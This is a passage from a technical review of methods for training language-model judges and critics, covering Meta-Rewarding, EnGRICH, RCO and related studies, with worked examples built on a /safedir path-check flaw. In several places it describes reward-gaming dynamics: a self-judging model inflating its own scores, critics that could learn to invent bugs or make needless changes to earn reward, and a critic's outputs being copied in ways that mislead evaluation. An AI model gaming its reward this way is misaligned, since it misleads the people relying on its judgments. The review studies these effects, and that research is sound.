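As this example shows, most of the correction for position comes from swapping the order, and little comes from the weights. If the meta-judge picks a different judgment when the order is swapped, both judgments receive equal credit whatever the weights are. The weights affect only how strongly that tie pulls the two ratings together, and how much a win counts when the verdict from the other order is missing.

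### Better answers from much the same judge

The researchers compared this method with an earlier one, Self-Rewarding, in which the model trains only on pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates are corrected for answer length. The researchers also measured how well each model's scores reproduced human rankings of 580 answers.

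| Round | Win rate, no judge training | Win rate, with judge training | Correlation with people, no judge training | Correlation with people, with judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The original Llama model had a win rate of 22.9 percent. The full method raised it by 16.5 points and Self-Rewarding raised it by 12.6, so most of the gain did not require comparing judgments.

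The four-point gap in the last round is hard to interpret because it appeared two rounds after the researchers had stopped training on judgments, and because, with 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3 percent, each with a margin of about two points.

The two methods also used different length settings in the last round. The researchers treated answers with similar scores as equally good and chose the shortest. At the setting they used with judge training, if the best answer averaged 4.8 and the worst 3.8, they chose the shortest answer scoring 4.4 or above. Self-Rewarding used a much narrower band. When the researchers widened it, the win rate rose only from 35.5 to 35.8 percent, so the settings probably don't explain most of the gap.

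After training, the model was about as good a judge as before. The correlation between its judgments and people's rose to 0.38 after the second round but fell back to 0.33. Agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers was 56.0 percent for the original Llama model and 57.4 percent after four rounds. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5 percent of the choices made with judge training and 64.4 percent of those made without it.

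### How the meta-judge drifted

The researchers also recorded what the meta-judge tended to prefer in the first two rounds. Few other figures show how position affects a judge that compares judgments of the same answer.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The higher-scoring judgment wins | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Position figure, all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Position figure, pairs with equal scores | 47.8% | 87.8% |
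| Position figure, pairs with different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |

The paper does not define the position figure, but the caption describes a growing bias towards judgments in the first position, so the figure is probably the share of comparisons won by the judgment shown first. If so, a mild bias towards the second position became a strong bias towards the first.

The score and position figures can't both cover every comparison. If the higher score had won 97.7 percent of comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, the first position could have won at most 52.3 percent, not the reported 56.2. The score figure probably leaves out pairs on which the meta-judge contradicted itself.

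By the second round, the meta-judge seems to have simply chosen the judgment with the higher score, or the one shown first if the scores were equal. Pairs with equal scores are the best test of whether it weighed the reasons, because the scores give it no basis for choosing. If it chose the judgment shown first in 87.8 percent of these comparisons, it can have chosen the same judgment in both orders for at most a quarter of the pairs.

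Suppose the model judges the /safedir function twice. One judgment gives it five points for being clear and complete, and the other gives it two because startswith() lets neighbouring directories through. A meta-judge that prefers high scores will pick the first. The resulting preference pair teaches the model to overlook the security flaw and praise the code.

The likely cause is a feedback loop. The meta-judge's slight preference for high scores in the first round gave high-scoring judgments an advantage in every comparison with a lower-scoring one. The researchers then kept only the top and bottom judgments, which exaggerated the difference. Training on those pairs made the model give higher scores, and the same model then served as the meta-judge. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9,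 although it had been told to use whole points. As more answers scored near the maximum, the scores became less useful for telling them apart.

Neither the swap nor the weights could stop this. A preference for high scores, like a preference for length, passes the swap test, so these verdicts earn full credit. The weights correct for position only after the model has given its verdicts, and do not train it to ignore the order. They also cannot restore information lost to the position effect. If the judgment shown first won every comparison, the weight of a first-place win would be zero, every entry in the battle matrix would be zero, and the choice of training pair would be random.

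The preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* described the Elo scores as a more accurate reward signal because they account for position. The version published in November 2025 still says they account for position but no longer calls them more accurate.

The meta-judge had a third bias, toward longer judgments. To keep the model from becoming wordier, the researchers dropped any pair whose winning judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second. This limits the length of winners but does not remove the bias, because a 900-character judgment that beat a 300-character one only for its length would still enter the training data.

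The researchers trained the model on judgments only in the first two rounds and on answers alone in the last two. They report that position bias persisted and hindered improvement in the third round, and that rising scores made the judge less able to distinguish between answers. The preference for high scores may have done more harm than position bias, because a pair of contradictory verdicts counts as a tie, whereas a consistent preference for inflated scores produces wrong labels.

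This was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a stronger meta-judge might give more weight to the reasons. Still, a developer who repeats the process can check for drift with little extra work by recording three figures in each round: the average score on a fixed set of answers, how often the higher score wins a comparison, and how often the first position wins. A rise in the average score on unchanged answers means the judge's standard has changed.

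A different judge does not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers used a larger outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose between answers, the first-round win rate was 24.6 percent, compared with 27.9 percent when they used the model's own scores. They suspect the outside model favoured long answers.

### Choosing judgments by a known score

Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, also had a model learn from its own judgments, but used correct scores from labelled data to choose between them. They trained a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write ten judgments of each answer. They paired judgments whose scores matched the label with judgments whose scores didn't, treating the matching ones as better. They trained the judge on these pairs and repeated the process once with a smaller sample.

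They also tested other ways of choosing the pairs. The table gives each judge's score on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, and its correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench, where it scores answers one at a time.

| Basis for choosing the better judgment | RewardBench | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (judge before this training) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Known score, with the worse judgment at least 2 points away | 0.75 | 0.52 |
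| Known score, with the worse judgment at least 1 point away | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Most common of the ten scores | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| The model's own ratings, two variants | 0.71 and 0.68 | 0.51 and 0.49 |

Using the known score worked best, but only when the two judgments were far enough apart. With the smaller gap, the model's correlation with human judgments fell below where it started. Using the model's own ratings helped less, and one variant didn't help at all.

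Trivedi and colleagues looked into why and found that their model, too, favoured judgments with higher scores when it acted as a meta-judge, even though they had explicitly told it not to let a high or low score affect its rating. The meta-judge rated judgments one at a time from 1 to 5, so direct comparison does not cause this bias. The bias was present before the judge had trained on any of these pairs, much like the 63 percent preference in the first round of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Repeated training on its own verdicts seems to amplify a preference that the model already has.

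A known score prevents inflation, because a judgment that awards too many points cannot be chosen as the better one. The second round of training raised the RewardBench score from 0.75 to 0.76. In the main results, the correlation with human judgments on BiGGen Bench was 0.50 after the first round and 0.52 after the second. Two rounds are too few to show that the method would remain stable over more rounds.

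But a known score can't be used to check whether the reasons behind a judgment are good. Suppose the label for the /safedir function is two points. In one judgment, the model gives the function two points because it has no docstring. In another, it identifies the hole in the startswith() check but gives the function four. The first judgment is preferred because its score matches the label, so the model learns from a trivial reason.

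Trivedi and colleagues expected a judge that gave better scores to give better reasons too. To test this, they had three volunteers compare explanations from two judges that had given the same score, so the score could not influence the choice. The volunteers preferred the new judge's explanation to the original judge's 55 percent of the time. They preferred it 69 percent of the time to the explanation from a judge trained only on good judgments, with no bad ones for contrast. Training on pairs of good and bad judgments seems to have improved the reasons, but the gain over the original judge was small.

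### Training against an outside standard

Many later methods also rely on a known outcome. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* pairs judgments that pick the answer people preferred with judgments that pick the other one, then trains the judge on these pairs. The judge has to choose between two answers, so rating both highly doesn't help it. Always choosing the first answer doesn't help either if the better answer comes first half the time.

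In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scaled up training on preference pairs to 680,000 examples, using three kinds of pair. One kind trains the judge to write meaningful critiques, another to reach accurate verdicts, and the third to recognise good and bad answers. Their 8-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o on benchmarks for comparing two answers. This suggests that the poor results of self-training did not come from the model's small size or from preference pairs as such.

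Some judges have kept improving beyond two rounds of self-training without human labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge of text and images for four rounds on synthetic pairs. Its results on two outside benchmarks improved by 10 percent on average in the first round and by about 3 percent in each later one. In a blind check of 20 examples, the later version's reasoning was better in 55 percent of cases and the early version's in 10 percent. That sample is small, but the benchmark gains are better evidence of improvement than the judge's evaluation of itself.

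Other researchers avoid self-judging. *Semantic Voting* (2025) argues that a model's preference for its own work makes self-judging unfair and easier to exploit during training, and that small models often lack the skill to judge well. Its method improves a model on open-ended tasks without self-judging.

Human critiques are a more direct standard for judging a model's reasons than known verdicts are, but they are scarce. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses the shortage by training a second model, MetaRM, on data with human critiques to predict how well a new critique would match a human one. The researchers then use its predictions on data that has only verdicts.

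*EnGRICH* keeps more of what people wrote. Its training data contains 60,000 pairs of answers, all labelled with the better answer, but only 12,000 come with human critiques. The judge being trained compares two answers and explains its verdict. A second model writes the checklist of reasons, and a third checks the explanation against it. If the explanation covers *m* points correctly, omits *u* and misstates *e*, its score is

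*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

An explanation with three correct points, one omission and one misstatement has a *q* of 6/9, or 0.67. The judge scores 0 for a wrong verdict, however good its explanation, and 1 plus a multiple of *q* for a right one.

The model that writes the checklists continues to train alongside the judge, and here the method does compare critiques. Each checklist has to rank several critiques of the same pair of answers. It earns more if it ranks critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Where a human critique is available, it also has to rank critiques with equally right or wrong verdicts in the order that the human critique implies. For one such pair of critiques, the reward is

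log( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) )

where *d* is the score of the critique that should rank higher minus the score of the other. If a checklist gives them 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is −0.55. If it gives them equal scores, the reward is −0.69, so the checklist that separates them does better.

The model that writes the checklists has to reproduce an external ranking, unlike the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The model that checks explanations against the checklist stays fixed during this stage, so the two models cannot drift together.

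An experiment in *EnGRICH* suggests that updating a grader is not harmful in itself. With Gemma3-12B as the judge, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 70.3 percent with the full method and 66.7 percent when the researchers stopped training the checklist writer after its initial training. The share of correct verdicts with unreliable explanations rose from 17.1 to 23.0 percent. The trouble in the earlier study probably came from updating the grader without an outside standard.

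Rewarding the explanations mattered too. Without that part of the reward, 25.8 percent of correct verdicts had unreliable explanations. GPT-5.5 labeled the explanations by comparing them with human critiques, so this result does not depend on the checklists used in training.

*EnGRICH* also tested the MetaRM method, and it helped much less. With Gemma3-12B, average accuracy was 67.2 percent for MetaRM and 67.4 percent for training on verdicts alone. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 66.3 and 65.9 percent. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that judges trained with MetaRM consistently beat those trained only on verdicts. Each study's results favour its own method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

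The better judge also produced a model that wrote better answers. *EnGRICH* used several judges to train the same small model for 100 steps. The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 39.6 to 42.8 percent with the paper's own judge, and to 40.5 percent with a judge trained only on verdicts. On a test of following precise instructions, training with the paper's judge raised the model's score from 84.8 to 87.1 percent, while training with the verdict-only judge lowered it to 83.7 percent.

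The checklist score has one important gap for critiques of code because it counts only points on the checklist. Suppose a developer applied it to Critique 1 of the /safedir function, using a checklist that contains the startswith() flaw and the problem with symbolic links. Critique 1 covers one point and omits the other, so it scores 2/3. Its false claim about /safedir/../etc/passwd matches neither point, so it does not lower the score. A critic trained on this score alone could still learn to invent bugs, so the developer would also need to check each reported bug against the code.

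## Whether the preferred critique leads to a better answer

A judge's verdicts are *reliable* if it gives the same ones when asked again, with the critiques in either order. They are *valid* if the critique it picks does its job better than the other. A judge that always picks the longer critique gives perfectly reliable verdicts, but they are often invalid.

One way to test validity is to have a model revise the answer using each critique and compare the revised answers, which researchers call *refinements*. *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark with five mathematical tasks and three multiple-choice ones, scores critiques by the corrections they lead to. Sun and colleagues used refinements to check MetaCritique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* trains critics on the quality of the refinements and compares them with critics trained on a judge's choice between critiques.

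### Scoring a critique by its refinements

The method is called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). A critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer produces five refinements from each critique. Qwen-2.5-72B then compares every refinement with the original answer. This judge compares answers and never sees the critiques. The *critique utility* of a critique *c* is

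CU(*c*) = (1/*M*) × Σ PS(*y*_j, *y*₀)

Here *y*₀ is the original answer, *y*_j is one of the *M* refinements, and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the refinement, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so the utility is the average of ten verdicts. Critique 1 of the /safedir function might produce these:

| Refinement | Refinement shown first | Refinement shown second |
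|---|---|---|
| Uses realpath() and commonpath() | 1 | 1 |
| Uses commonpath() only | 1 | 1 |
| Checks for "/safedir/" with a final slash | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only adds a needless check for ".." | 1 | 0 |
| No longer runs | 0 | 0 |

The total is 6.5, so the utility is 0.65. The fourth refinement is based on the hallucinated bug in Critique 1, and the judge picks whichever version comes first.

RCO then adjusts how likely the critic is to write each critique. The target is

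new probability / old probability = e^(CU/β) / average of e^(CU/β) over the four critiques

With β at 0.1, as in the study, critiques with utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 should become 3.4, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.02 times as likely as before. These multipliers depend on the size of the gaps between utilities, but a preference pair records only which critique was preferred.

The baseline, DPCO (direct preferences of critique optimisation), instead trains the critic on Qwen-2.5-72B's choices between two critiques. Qwen's prompts allow ties and list six criteria (accuracy, clarity, constructiveness, objectivity, thoroughness and tone), with instructions to focus on the suggestions for improvement. Qwen also gets the correct answer for mathematics problems, but it gets no tests or known bug for code.

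The researchers state that they swapped the order of the refinements when judging them. For critiques, they say only that they removed invalid and inconsistent judgments, which implies a swap test. They kept 56,535 pairs of critiques for each critic. Four models answering 10,000 prompts, with two pairs of critiques per answer, would give 80,000 pairs, so the filter apparently removed about 29 percent.

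### Refinements from the two kinds of critic

The researchers trained five critics with each method and tested them on 2,500 new prompts. GPT-4 compared each refined answer with the original. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the refined answer, counting each tie as half.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on chosen critiques (DPCO) | Trained on refinements (RCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
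| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

Models that revised their own answers without a critique reached 72.6 percent. With DPCO critics they scored about the same, while RCO critics added 6 to 12 points. Training on chosen critiques still improved the weaker critics. UltraCM-13B gained 10.2 points from DPCO, two thirds of what it gained from RCO.

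GPT-4's comparisons are biased towards RCO because they measure nearly the same thing that RCO trains for. Program tests do not have this problem. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, 35.8 percent of the original answers passed. After refinement, the average pass rate across the five critics was 36.6 percent with untrained critics, 37.2 percent with DPCO and 39.7 percent with RCO. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, the rates were 39.3, 39.0 and 41.1 percent. RCO still has an advantage on these tests, but a much smaller one than in GPT-4's comparisons. Its advantage was larger in school mathematics, where answers refined using LLaMA-3-8B's critiques were right 58.1, 60.8 and 71.0 percent of the time.

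### The critiques people liked

Three doctoral students compared pairs of critiques of 200 answers. In each pair, one critique came from an RCO critic and the other from one of three rivals. The students also compared the refined answers that LLaMA-2-7B wrote using these critiques. The table gives RCO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

| RCO critic (LLaMA-3-8B) against | Lead when people compared critiques | Lead when people compared refinements |
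|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| The same model with DPCO | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, untrained | 50.5 | 19.5 |

People liked DPCO's critiques far more than those of the other two alternatives to RCO, yet RCO's refinements beat those of all three by about the same margin. The three alternatives were never compared directly with each other, and each of RCO's leads has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences between the alternatives' refinements. A stronger model than LLaMA-2-7B might also have used the better critiques more effectively.

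The mismatch depended on the task. On the 40 code answers, people preferred both RCO's critiques and its refinements to DPCO's, by 27.5 and 52.5 points respectively. On question answering, people preferred DPCO's critiques by 7.5 points but RCO's refinements by 10, though 40 answers are too few to conclude much from either difference.

Refinements were also easier for people to judge than critiques, at least in this study. Any two raters gave the same verdict on 74 to 80 percent of refinements but only 59 to 63 percent of critiques.

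The raters gave accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness as a main reason for each preference. According to the researchers, RCO's critiques stood out as correct and clear, with suggestions a model could follow. DPCO's critiques contained more thorough analysis, but their suggestions were vaguer and were sometimes based on a misreading of the answer. One question was what a steel rocking chair is made of. The DPCO critic recommended citing academic studies, and LLaMA-2-7B then cited apparently made-up research on rocking chairs from a materials science journal.

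### Is choosing between critiques the problem?

The researchers conclude that critics should learn from refinements rather than from direct preferences between critiques, but RCO and DPCO also differ in other ways. RCO bases each critique's reward on ten verdicts, while DPCO appears to use two. RCO also learns from the size of the differences in reward, and it trains five times on 8,000 answers, while DPCO trains once on 40,000.

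The number of verdicts is probably not the main reason for the gap. When the researchers cut RCO to two critiques per answer and one refinement per critique, it did slightly worse but still beat DPCO. The quality of the judge doesn't explain the gap either. RCO's LLaMA-3-8B critic reached 77.5 percent with PairRM, a judge that picked the better answer only 54.2 percent of the time on RewardBench, while DPCO reached 72.9 percent with a judge that was right 86.1 percent of the time. RCO's critic reached 82.6 percent when its untrained version judged the refinements, which is better than *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* might lead one to expect from self-judging.

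None of these experiments separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the training objective. To do that, the researchers could have used critique utility to choose the preference pairs and trained on them with DPCO's method. They could also have tested Qwen's verdicts directly, without training anything, by counting how often the critique it preferred had the higher utility, but the paper doesn't report this.

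Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter critic of creative writing with the same objective but different rewards, then measured how much the critiques improved answers that initially scored 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback or reward | Improvement |
|---|---|
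| No critique, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| Critic rewarded for critiques a judge rated highly | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better refinements | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for both, if the refinement followed the critique | 2.78 |

Rewarding good refinements beat rewarding good critiques by only 0.21 points. The judge rated critiques one at a time, so this does not test pairwise verdicts, and creative writing has no correct answer that would expose a plausible but mistaken critique. Still, the small gap suggests that RCO's large advantage comes partly from its training method. The third reward worked best because it required the critique to identify a real weakness, the reviser to follow the critique, and that aspect of the text to improve.

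Training on direct choices between critiques can also produce a useful critic of code. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to advise larger coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps. After learning from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, the critic wrote ten critiques at each of many points in an agent's work. The judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, picked the best and the worst without considering any refinements. The researchers kept a pair only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst was not.

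They then tested whether agents could fix 500 real software problems, checking the fixes with hidden tests. The share of problems solved rose with all six agents when the critic had trained on these pairs:

| Agent | Before training on chosen critiques | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 35.2% | 35.8% |
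| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 27.6% | 28.2% |

The smallest gain is only three problems, and the researchers tested for statistical significance only against a baseline with no critic. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training. Even so, the result suggests that direct choices between critiques can be useful for training. Gandhi and colleagues had a strong judge look for two qualities and discarded pairs without a clear difference. DPCO used a weaker judge, six broad criteria and arbitrary pairs, and the critiques in many of those pairs may have been about equally good.

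### Finding fault and helping to fix it

Studies that check revised answers against tests or known answers show that a critic can become much better at recognising wrong answers without helping to correct them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of competition programs in two stages. They first trained it on example critiques written by a model that had access to test results. They then rewarded it whenever the revised program passed all its tests. The table shows percentages of all programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.9 percent of which were initially correct.

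| Source of the critique | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder itself | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Critic after both stages | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The first stage raised the critic's F1 from 61 to 69 percent for telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but programs revised with its critiques were no better than those revised with Qwen2.5-Coder's own critiques. The second stage barely changed the F1 but improved the revised programs.

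*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in mathematics. Training on example critiques raised a critic's accuracy at judging solutions from 51.8 to 80.6 percent, but refinement accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 percent. Many critiques reached the right judgment through poor reasoning or offered only vague advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct judgments raised refinement accuracy to 18.5 percent, and adding a reward for successful refinements raised it to 21.2 percent.

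Models that judge answers may have the same weakness when they write critiques. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), none of the judge models wrote critiques that improved answers across the task categories. Their critiques tended to focus on style.

Rewarding only the refinement causes the opposite problem. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several such rewards for a small model that critiques answers to school mathematics problems. Rewarding a correct final answer made the critic too cautious, so it left too many wrong answers alone. When most of the reward was for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and led the reviser to spoil correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore first reward the critic for judging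 correctness, then add the reward for refinement while keeping the first.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, apply a similar scheme to web pages, which they test by running them in a browser. The critic reads the code and predicts which of the page's requirements it meets. Its diagnostic score is

*D* = share of failed requirements it catches + share of satisfied requirements it accepts − 1

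A critic gains nothing by calling everything broken, because it then scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Its helpfulness score, *H*, is the average browser score of the refinements minus that of the original page. The critic's reward is *D* for the first 15 training updates and *H* plus a multiple of *D* after that. The full method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark by 11.3 points to 41.5, but it also trained the same model to write and revise pages, so the critic accounts for only part of the gain.

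### When a better answer is the wrong test

The best critique of a correct answer is that it is correct. Under RCO, that critique would probably lead to an unchanged answer, a tie and a utility of 0.5. A request for a docstring could score higher if the judge favored code with docstrings, so the critic would learn to find something to change. Program tests would score both critiques equally, since both versions of the code would pass.

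Tests do at least show when a critique makes a correct answer wrong. In the study by Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder's own critiques led it to break about 23 percent of its correct programs. The first stage of training raised this to 38 percent, and the second lowered it to 11 percent. The risk is greater when most answers are already right. Qwen2.5-Coder solved one set of simple exercises 77.8 percent of the time, but only 74.6 percent after five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o.

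Tests also miss flaws they do not cover. If no test tries to open /safedir_backup/keys.txt, the original function passes, and a critique gets no credit for pointing out the flaw. False claims can also go unpenalized. Critique 1's false warning about /safedir/../etc/passwd might lead the reviser to add a redundant check, which would not harm the program or lower the critique's score.

The result also depends on the reviser. Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same reviser's answers barely improved. With the critiques held fixed, larger revisers improved their answers much more. Revision can therefore fail because the reviser cannot apply a sound critique, or succeed because a strong reviser makes up for a poor one.

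A critic can also get a good result by writing the solution itself. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice, agents solved 32 of 50 problems, compared with 22 when it gave only general guidance. But in 23 of the 50 cases with detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30 percent of the lines in its final fix from the critic, which happened only once with general guidance. Copying is fine for a developer who only wants working code, but it makes the result misleading for one who wants to know whether the critic can explain a fault.

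Chance can also make the worse critique look better. Suppose refinements from one critique pass the tests 60 percent of the time and those from another 40 percent. With one refinement each, the better critique has more passing refinements in 36 percent of trials, the worse one does in 16 percent, and the rest are ties. With five refinements each, those figures are 63 percent and 17 percent. A developer who uses refinements to check a judge's verdicts therefore needs many pairs of critiques or many refinements per critique.

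Some critiques are for people who will not revise anything. A manager deciding whether to release the /safedir function needs to know that it can expose private files and how serious that is. The critique "Use realpath() and commonpath()" would probably lead to an excellent refinement, but the manager would learn neither of these things from it. A false warning that a reviser could safely ignore might delay the release. A better test of these critiques is whether the reader makes the right decision, and how quickly.
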